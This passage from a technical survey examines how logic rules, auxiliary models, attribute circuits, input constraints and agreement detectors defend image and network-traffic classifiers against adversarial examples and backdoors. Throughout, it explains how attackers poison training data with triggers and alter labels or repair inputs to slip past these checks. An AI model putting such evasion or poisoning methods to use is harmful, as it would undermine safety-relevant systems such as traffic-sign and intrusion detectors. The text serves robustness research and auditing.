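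Every main class, including the 99 that are wrong for a given picture, has a completely consistent combination of labels. For example, if an attacker alters a picture of a beaver until the classifier labels it "rose" and "flowers", the labels don't contradict each other.

A small constructed count shows how rules about attributes differ from a hierarchy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a zebra and gives it the traits "mammal", "hoofs", "ungulate", "black stripes" and "white", and no others. An attacker wants to replace "zebra" with another of the seven ANIMALS species without breaking a rule. The table shows how many labels other than the species the attacker must change under three sets of rules:

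- The hierarchy contains only the groups "mammal" and "bird". Each species implies its group, each group implies one of its species, and exactly one group applies.
- The attribute rules are the actual ANIMALS rules.
- The two-way rules add the reverse of each species rule, for example that every tiger is a tawny carnivore with black stripes.

| Wrong species | Hierarchy | Attribute rules | Two-way rules |
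|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cheetah | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Giraffe | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Albatross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Penguin | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ostrich | 2 | 1 | 5 |

If the attacker changes only the species, three of the six wrong answers satisfy the hierarchy, but none satisfies the attribute rules. This fits the black-box results, where MKA targeted only the species.

However, the attribute rules have a serious gap because no ANIMALS rule has a species as its premise. If the attacker also removes "black stripes" or "white", the zebra rule no longer applies, and the rules allow all six wrong species. The classifier could then label the picture a penguin with hoofs. For the three birds, the attacker needs fewer changes to satisfy the attribute rules than to satisfy the hierarchy.

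The two-way rules close this gap. To turn the zebra into a tiger, the attacker has to add the labels "carnivore" and "tawny" and remove "white". But the designer must make sure the reverse rules are true of the labels. If "long legs" means the legs are visible, a photograph of a giraffe's head breaks the rule that every giraffe has long legs.

This count simplifies by treating every label as equally hard to change. If the outputs are strongly paired, the traits may change along with the species without extra effort from the attacker. The count still helps find gaps in the rules before anyone trains a classifier.

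### Reachability in backdoor attacks

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) arrived at a similar idea in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, which studies backdoors that attackers plant during training. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and gives those images false labels. The trained model works normally except on images with the trigger, for which it gives the answer the attacker chose. MKA instead alters inputs to a model whose training nobody has tampered with.

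The researchers compared ordinary neural networks with DeepProbLog, a system in which a network recognises concepts and a logic program derives the answer from them. In the multiplication task, the network reads a handwritten digit from an image, and the program multiplies it by a second digit supplied as a number. The attacker could alter the images and their labels but not the program or the second digit. Both kinds of model used the same image network and data, 10% of which the attacker had poisoned.

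Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target answer as the largest share of inputs for which the program would produce that answer if the image were always read the same way. In multiplication, the target 0 has a reachability of 100%, because reading every triggered image as 0 makes the product 0. The target 24 has a reachability of about 10%, because reading the image as 6, for instance, gives 24 only when the second digit is 4. The target 13 has a reachability of 0%, because no two digits have a product of 13.

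The table compares reachability with the success rate of BadNet, an attack that uses a patch as its trigger. The success rate is the share of inputs that got the attacker's answer when the trigger was added, counting only inputs the model answered correctly without it.

| Task | Target | Reachability (%) | Success on ordinary network (%) | Success on DeepProbLog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 13 | 0 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
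| Multiplication | 24 | 10.2 | 80.7 | 10.0 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Addition | 13 | 10.5 | 99.9 | 10.1 |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 0 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| Driving | Forward | 100 | 97.9 | 97.3 |

The logic completely blocked attacks whose target output contradicted it, such as telling a car to go forward and stop at the same time. It hardly hindered attacks that aimed for an output the rules allow, such as telling the car to go forward when it shouldn't. The network inside DeepProbLog still learned to recognise the trigger, so only the logic provided protection.

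When the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a particular one, the logic usually gave little protection. BadNet succeeded on 92.6% of inputs to DeepProbLog in the addition task and on 95.7% in the driving task. If the digits to be added are 5 and 8, reading the 5 as a 7 gives 15 instead of 13, which is wrong but still a possible sum of two digits. Multiplication was an exception for several attacks, which the researchers attribute to its large number of possible answers.

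These percentages don't predict how well knowledge-based rejection works, because the attacks differ and DeepProbLog never rejects an input. Its program prevents contradictory answers instead of detecting them. In addition, reachability is an upper limit only if the trigger makes the network classify every image as the same concept.

But any set of rules has the same limit. The rules must allow every prediction that is correct for some legitimate input, so an attacker who wants a zebra labelled as an ordinary tiger always has a consistent set of labels to aim for. A yes-or-no test of reachability can't rank such targets, which is why the count above is the number of labels the attacker has to change.

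The arithmetic results also suggest that rules are stronger when they use information the attacker can't change, such as the second digit, which sets the limit of about 10%. In ANIMALS, the classifier predicts the species and the traits from the same image, so the attacker can influence both. A factory system could compare its prediction with the order record for the machine on the conveyor belt, so an attacker would have to tamper with both the record and the image to get a wrong answer past the rule. Corallo and colleagues also propose adding trusted context to tasks that use a single image, but they haven't tested it.

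### Rules learned from data

Writing rules takes expert knowledge, which Mumuni and Mumuni say limits where the method can be used. They suggest learning the rules instead with Logic Explained Networks, which are neural networks whose decisions a program can convert into logical formulas (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, *Logic Explained Networks*, 2021).

The inputs to such a network are scores for concepts that people understand, such as "black stripes", and the outputs are classes, such as "zebra". Training encourages the network to rely on few concepts, and a pruning step removes the least important ones. In one version, the program then lists which of the remaining concepts are true and which are false in each example that the network assigns to a class. It joins the concepts within an example with "and" and the examples with "or". If the network assigns a class when exactly one of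 two concepts is present, the resulting rule is "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) use a measure based on entropy to select the concepts.

In their supervised experiments, Ciravegna and colleagues extracted rules that work in both directions. A two-way rule for zebras would cover both when to assign the label "zebra" and what follows from it. The ANIMALS rules lack the second part.

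A learned rule describes the data or model it came from, and either can be wrong. Ciravegna and colleagues give the example of a rule that an image shows a wolf if and only if it shows snow and trees. A person reading the rule can see that the training photographs were biased. But if a designer used it to reject inputs, the system would penalise a correct prediction of "dog" for a dog in a snowy forest, while the wrong prediction "wolf" would satisfy the rule. The system would also penalise a correctly labelled wolf on grass.

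The risk is greatest when the rules come from the classifier they are meant to check. Ciravegna and colleagues' logic networks can be trained to imitate another model, which helps explain how that model works. *PyTorch, Explain!* (2021), which presents a library for these networks, notes that the input concepts can themselves be a classifier's predictions. If the classifier often mistakes cushions for cats and also labels them "furry", the extracted rule may treat furry cushions as cats, and the classifier's mistakes would then satisfy it. The designer should therefore learn rules from labels that people have checked.

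Ciravegna and colleagues propose measuring a rule's accuracy, which is how well it predicts the true labels, and its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the network's answers. A rule with high fidelity and low accuracy describes the network's mistakes well, so it is unsuitable for rejecting inputs.

Noisy human labels can also cause problems. Ciravegna and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with noisy labels for 312 attributes. To reduce the noise, they gave an attribute to every photograph of a species if at least half of that species' photographs were labelled with it. They then kept only the attributes shared by at least ten species, which left 108.

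Cleaning the labels so that every photograph of a species has the same attributes makes it easier to learn tidy rules about species, but it could weaken a rejection check. A photograph is labelled with the species' tail attributes even if a branch hides the bird's tail, so a classifier trained on these labels could learn to infer attributes from the species instead of looking for them. An attack that changes the predicted species might then change the predicted attributes to match, and the outputs would still satisfy the rules.

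### Auditing the rules before use

A designer can find most of these faults with a few hundred carefully labelled images and a set of simulated attacks:

1. **Test each rule on the true labels.** People label every class that the rule mentions, and a program counts the exceptions among images for which the premise is true. If there are none in 300 representative images, the real exception rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). This step also finds rules that contradict each other, because no correct set of labels can satisfy them all.
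2. **Compare the true labels with the classifier's outputs.** If the true labels obey a rule but the outputs often break it, the classifier is probably bad at recognising one of the classes. It needs better training data for that class, or the rule needs a lower weight.
3. **Look for easy wrong answers.** For each pair of main classes that an attacker might want to swap, the designer counts how many other labels must change to keep the prediction consistent. If the answer is none or one, another attribute rule, a reverse rule or information from outside the image may help.
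4. **Remove rules from the check.** The designer removes one rule at a time without retraining the classifier, resets τ to keep the same false rejection rate, and repeats the black-box and rule-aware attacks. If fewer errors get through without a rule, it is doing harm. Removing random groups of rules as well shows whether several of them do the same job.
5. **Compare classifiers trained with and without the rules.** Besides unreliable auxiliary predictions, a better result without them can point to false rules.
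6. **Measure the final system on new images.** The designer chose the rules by their results on the earlier images, so those results are likely to be too favourable.

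## Other ways to check or correct predictions with knowledge

A system can use a tested set of rules to correct a wrong answer instead of rejecting the input. It can also apply the rules to the input rather than to the labels. Some detectors need no rules and only compare two predictions that should agree.

| Method | What the system checks | What it does on conflict | What the attacker must control |
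|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rejection | Whether the predicted labels obey the rules | Refuses the input | Enough labels to keep the violation score below τ |
| Correction by auxiliary models | Whether the main model's answer fits the auxiliary models' answers | Chooses the answer with the most weighted support | The main model and enough auxiliary models to outweigh the rest |
| Correction by attributes | How closely the predicted attributes match each class | Chooses a class with similar attributes | More attributes than the system can correct |
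| Input constraints | Whether the input's features can occur together | Discards the input | A valid set of features that the model misclassifies |
| Agreement between predictions | Whether two predictions match | Refuses the input | Both predictions at once |

### Correcting an answer with auxiliary models

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) supplement an untrusted main model with auxiliary models that make simpler predictions. If the main model recognises stop signs, one auxiliary model might detect the word "STOP" and another an octagonal shape. Detecting the word is enough to conclude that the sign is a stop sign, whereas the octagonal shape is necessary but not sufficient.

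For each possible answer, the system adds up the weights of the statements that the answer satisfies. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to that total. Suppose the main model has a weight of 1 and each auxiliary model has a weight of 2:

| Picture | Main model | Word "STOP" | Octagon | Total for "stop sign" | Total for "other sign" | Probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
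| Altered speed limit sign | Stop sign | No | No | 3 | 4 | 0.27 |
| The same, octagon detector also fooled | Stop sign | No | Yes | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Altered stop sign | Other sign | Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 | 0.73 |
| The same, word detector also fooled | Other sign | No | Yes | 4 | 5 | 0.27 |

In the first row, the label "stop sign" agrees with the main model but breaks the octagon rule, so the system overrules the main model. To get the wrong answer accepted, the attacker also has to fool the octagon detector. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, a 2020 paper on a similar pipeline, also argues that if an attacker fools one model but not a second, the rule connecting them makes the wrong answer less likely.

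Gürel and colleagues learned the weights from labelled examples, so a model that stays accurate under attack gets more influence. They tested the system on 12 types of German traffic sign. The table shows its accuracy when the main model was an ordinary network. The budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, presumably on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

| Budget | Main model alone (%) | With auxiliary models (%) |
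|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 67.3 | 85.4 |
| 8 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| 16 | 13.5 | 48.9 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 26.1 |

Against an attack that imitates stickers on a stop sign, accuracy rose from 5% to 87.5%. The most effective existing defence in that test, which trains the network on pictures with small patches covered up, already reached 90% without auxiliary models and 100% with them. All the percentages in this test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that it used about 40 images, so the 10-point gain may come from only four images.

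The white-box attacks behind these figures targeted only the main model and not the shape, colour and content detectors, so the figures are too optimistic for an attacker who knows about the detectors. Gürel and colleagues also ran black-box attacks using a substitute trained to imitate the whole pipeline, and report improvements there too. But a substitute gives the attacker less accurate guidance than the pipeline itself.

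With correction, a legitimate user always gets an answer. But auxiliary models can overrule a correct main model, which probably explains the drop from 99.4% to 98.3% on unaltered signs. The system also gives no warning of an attack unless the designer makes it record the conflicts it resolves.

### Correcting an answer from its attributes

In the second design, no main model predicts the class directly. A neural probabilistic circuit first recognises attributes such as colour and shape, then works out the class from them. The circuit is a compact model of how often each combination of attributes occurs with each class. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, calculate the probability of a class as

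sum over all attribute combinations of P(combination given the image) × P(class given the combination).

If the attributes are independent given the image, an attack provably can't change the class probabilities by more than it changes the attribute probabilities. The circuit therefore adds no weakness, but it doesn't correct wrong attributes either.

Their example is a round, red no-entry sign with a slash. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "red" to 0.2 and raises "blue" to 0.8, while "circle" and "slash" stay at 0.95. The correct combination, "red, circle, slash", now has a probability of 0.18, and "blue, circle, slash" has 0.72. If the training data contains no blue no-entry signs, the 0.72 contributes almost nothing to the right answer. Chen and Zhao's robust version counts combinations that differ slightly from a class's usual attributes as evidence for that class, so it adds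 the two probabilities and gives the no-entry attributes a weight of 0.90.

How many wrong attributes the robust version can tolerate depends on how different the classes are. If any two classes differ in at least d attributes, the limit is

r = (d − 1) / 2, rounded down.

The system can correct one attribute when d is 3 and two when d is 5. Beyond this limit, a correction can produce the wrong class. Suppose two classes have the attribute values 0, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 2. If an attack changes the first class to 2, 0, 0, the nearest class is still the right one. If it changes two attributes and produces 2, 2, 0, the system changes the third attribute to 2 and returns the wrong class. A system that refused every unfamiliar combination would catch both attacks. This matches Tramèr's comparison with error-correcting codes.

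Chen and Zhao tested both versions on pictures of several handwritten digits, where each digit is an attribute and the task is to add them up. With five digits and a max-norm budget of 0.11, an attack on one digit cut the ordinary version's accuracy to below 40%, while the robust version's accuracy stayed above 80%. With three digits and one under attack, the robust version was up to 45 points more accurate than the best competing model. Its lead tended to shrink when the number of attacked digits exceeded r. On synthetic pictures of faces, the two versions did almost equally well.

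These results depend on how the researchers built the collections, because they included only combinations of attributes that kept the classes at least three to five attributes apart. In the full collection of German traffic signs, some classes differ in a single attribute, so r is 0 and the robust version can't correct anything. Adding useful new attributes would increase the distance, but someone would have to label them. Chen and Zhao also mention listing an attribute twice. This raises d, but an attack that changes one copy also changes the other, so the duplicate seems unlikely to add real protection.

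The white-box attacks on the attribute network targeted attributes that the researchers chose in advance. An attacker who targeted the final class could look for the most useful attributes to change. The max norm also limits each pixel separately, so an attacker can alter a second digit without changing the first any less. The results for one attacked digit therefore don't show the most damage possible under that limit.

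### Where reasoning did not improve robustness

A broader evaluation, *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025), found that adding logic often made no difference or made matters worse. It compared ordinary networks with systems that, like DeepProbLog, combine a network with a logic program. The combined systems used Scallop, a programming language that lets training adjust the network through the logic. The attacker had white-box access to the whole system, including the logic, so these tests are closer to a fully informed attack than those on the traffic-sign pipeline.

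For CIFAR-10, the network predicted 11 concepts, such as "has wheels", "has hooves" and "is mammal". The program compared them with the concepts listed for each class. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 and ran for 100 steps. The table shows accuracy with and without an attack for this task and four others, calculated from the published accuracies and attack success rates. The ranges cover Scallop settings that use different numbers of possible explanations for an answer.

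| Task | Budget | Network alone: clean (%) | Network alone: attacked (%) | With logic: clean (%) | With logic: attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 77.2 | 2.2 | 70.8–71.5 | 1.9–4.1 |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 0.03 | 97.5 | 66.9 | 98.1–98.5 | 89.3–91.5 |
| Identify a leaf from its shape, margin and texture | 0.007 | 86.3 | 34.5 | 80.9–85.0 | 18.2–26.0 |
| Recognise a spoken word from its sounds | 0.001 | 86.2 | 29.0 | 84.8–87.7 | 11.1–16.2 |
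| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 0.03 | 72.6 | 20.8 | 72.7–73.4 | 0.7–2.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack defeated both kinds of system almost completely. Richards and colleagues write that the network alone remained more accurate under attack, but they report its accuracy as 2.2%, which is within the range of the systems with logic. Either way, the differences are too small to matter in practice, and the logic lowered accuracy on clean images by about six points.

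The concept table helps explain this result. Richards and colleagues chose the fewest concepts that could distinguish the classes, so one wrong concept can often change the class. Removing "has antlers" turns a deer into a horse, removing "has retractable claws" turns a cat into a dog, and removing "has wheels" turns a car into a ship. Eight of the ten classes differ from another class by only one concept, so Chen and Zhao's formula gives r = 0. In addition, a single network predicts all 11 concepts, so the attacker needs to alter only that network's outputs.

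Logic helped in the counting task, where the ordinary network had to learn to count from examples while the program counted exactly. Richards and colleagues found the clearest benefits in arithmetic and counting tasks like this one.

The path task shows that a system can use logic in an unintended way. The network was supposed to mark the dots and the connections between them, but it learned to switch a single dot on or off to encode its answer. The system with logic had slightly higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network, so a designer who looked only at accuracy might have chosen it. Plotting the intermediate predictions revealed the shortcut. A designer using rule-based rejection could also check whether the network predicts "hoofs" from the hoofs in a picture or from something else.

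### Checking the input's features

Some kinds of data have many strict relationships between their values, unlike photographs, whose pixels have few. For example, a record of internet traffic shouldn't contain TCP flags if the traffic used a different communication protocol. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, studied such relationships in data for detecting network intrusions and phishing. A system can discard an input that violates these relationships before it reaches the classifier.

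They learned the constraints from data with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant, which starts with every possible constraint and deletes each one that an observed input breaks. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, "uses TCP" and "has TCP flags". The algorithm starts with four constraints, each forbidding one combination of the features. It deletes one constraint when it sees an input with both TCP and flags, and another when it sees an input with neither. If no input has flags without TCP, the constraint forbidding that combination remains.

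The method needs representative, error-free data but no examples of invalid inputs. A single corrupted record with flags but no TCP would permanently delete the constraint that flags require TCP, and a legitimate combination that never occurs in the data would remain forbidden. The strictest constraints memorise the training data and would reject many new inputs, so Sheatsley and colleagues also used more general ones, which accept more inputs. They evaluated robustness with the loosest constraints because these give the attacker the most freedom.

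Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the constraints. A simple validity check would have stopped these examples, but an attacker who knows about the check can adapt. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore built an attack that first changes an input to mislead the classifier, then repairs it by searching for feature changes that satisfy all the constraints within the attacker's budget. They also designed a new attack that produces examples that are easier to repair.

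Enforcing the constraints restored accuracy by up to 34%, even against adapted attackers. This best result isn't typical, but it suggests that the constraints remove some attacks altogether instead of only forcing the attacker to take an extra step.

Rule-based rejection needs a neural network to recognise "hoofs" before it can check a rule about hoofs, and an attacker can mislead that network. A check on the input features reads the protocol and flags directly from the record, so the attacker has to produce a valid record. However, a valid record can still be malicious and misclassified. The method is also little help for photographs, because almost any small change to the pixels gives another valid picture.

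### Comparing parts with the whole, or two predictions

A system can also compare predictions about an object with predictions about its parts. VOGUES, a 2024 system by Muller and others, defends programs that track moving objects by reasoning about parts. An attacker who wants a car to pass as a person in such a design must change the overall label and make the parts look like a person's. The PASCAL-Part rules make a similar comparison, but one network predicts both the objects and their parts. Both approaches must also recognize parts reliably, and small parts caused problems for Melacci and colleagues.

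Part-based and rule-based detectors need knowledge about the objects they check. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) avoids this requirement by predicting the class label in two ways and rejecting the input if the predictions differ. A network turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each prediction is the class whose typical embedding is closest to it. One prediction measures closeness with KL divergence, which is sensitive to small changes spread over many numbers. The other uses a measure based on the L0 norm, which counts the numbers that differ by more than a threshold, so it is sensitive to large changes in a few of them.

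Li and Shoukry prove that, under certain conditions, no attack can make both measures pick the same wrong class. To change the KL prediction, the attack must move the embedding towards the typical embedding of the wrong class. To change the L0 prediction, it must change enough of the numbers by a large enough amount, which uses part of the attacker's limited budget. If the typical embeddings of the two classes differ enough, the remaining budget is too small to also change the KL prediction.

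The proof requires that the two measures agree on the correct class for unaltered images and that no number in the embedding changes by more than 3/16 of its original value. It also applies the attacker's budget to the embedding, whereas that budget normally applies to the image. A small change to an image can cause a large change in its embedding, so limiting pixel changes doesn't guarantee that the proof's conditions hold.

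On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, it caught 94%, but only 71% of its alarms were correct. If half the test images were attacks, the system rejected about 38% of legitimate Tiny-ImageNet images and 4% of legitimate CIFAR-10 images. A 38% rejection rate would be far too high for most products, and the share of correct alarms would fall further if attacks were rare.

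Li and Shoukry also examined attacks designed to evade their measures. An attack on the L0 measure alone spread its changes more evenly across the embedding, which made them harder to detect with that measure, so Li and Shoukry combined it with KL divergence. An attack on both measures made mostly small changes, with occasional large ones. This pattern supports their account of the trade-off but doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

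### Whether the checks fail together

All these methods depend on at least some predictions staying intact when an attack fools one of them. Suppose an attack fools the main model on 40% of images and an auxiliary model on 40%. If the failures are independent, it fools both on 16%. If both models fail on the same images, it fools both on 40%, and the auxiliary model adds no protection. If fooling one model makes the other harder to fool, as Li and Shoukry argue for their two measures, the attack could fool both on less than 16% of images.

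Gürel and colleagues assume independent errors in their theory. Suppose each auxiliary model correctly supports the right answer with probability α and wrongly opposes it with probability ε. With n models of each kind, sufficient and necessary, they show that in a simplified case the average accuracy on clean and attacked inputs is at least

1 − e^(−2n(α − ε)²).

With α at 0.7 and ε at 0.4, ten models of each kind guarantee 83% and twenty guarantee 97%, even if every attack fools the main model. But if all the auxiliary models made the same mistakes, twenty would be no better than one. An attacker who knows the whole system will also look for images that fool many models at once, so errors that were independent under one attack may not be under the next.

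Chen and Zhao's experiment on traffic signs provides the strongest evidence against relying on independence. They trained an independent two-layer network for each attribute, yet an attack on any one attribute greatly reduced the accuracy of others. They suggest that the networks had learned to use the same clues. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in the collection was white, so a network could predict the colour from the shape, and an attack that disguised the shape would also change the predicted colour. The robust version lost most of its advantage over the ordinary one on this collection.

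Chen and Zhao reduced the problem by generating attacks on randomly chosen attributes and training the networks to answer correctly despite them. Afterwards, an attack on one attribute did much less damage to the others, and both versions were more accurate under attack than the competing models. This suggests that separate networks need training that reduces their reliance on the same clues.

Errors that spread to other predictions can work against the attacker. If an attack on a sign's colour also produces a random wrong shape, the combination may match no real sign, in which case a system that rejects inputs would catch it. A system that corrects predictions is more likely to be misled, because it can tolerate only a limited number of errors and each extra one counts towards that limit. The most dangerous case for both systems is pairing, where the other predictions change to match the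 attacker's chosen class.

The protection also depends on the kind of attack. A sticker on a stop sign changes its surface but not its outline, so it doesn't affect a detector that uses only the outline. This may be one reason the auxiliary models helped so much against the sticker attack. A digital attack can change every pixel, including those along the edge of the sign. The auxiliary models gave less protection against digital attacks, and accuracy fell to 26.1% at the largest budget.

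Gürel and colleagues suggest using a traditional image-processing method to find octagons, which might make different mistakes from a neural network. A second sensor could help more. For example, a depth sensor could measure a sign's outline while a camera reads its surface, so a printed sticker would affect only the camera. But in the traffic-sign studies, all the models received the same picture, so the results don't show how much a second sensor would help.

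A designer can run two attacks with the same budget to measure how much the checks fail together. The first targets only the main model, and the designer records how often each auxiliary model gives the wrong answer on the altered images. The second targets all the models and tries to produce a wrong answer that they jointly support. If the first attack rarely gets past the system but the second often does, the system resisted the first because that attack ignored the auxiliary models.
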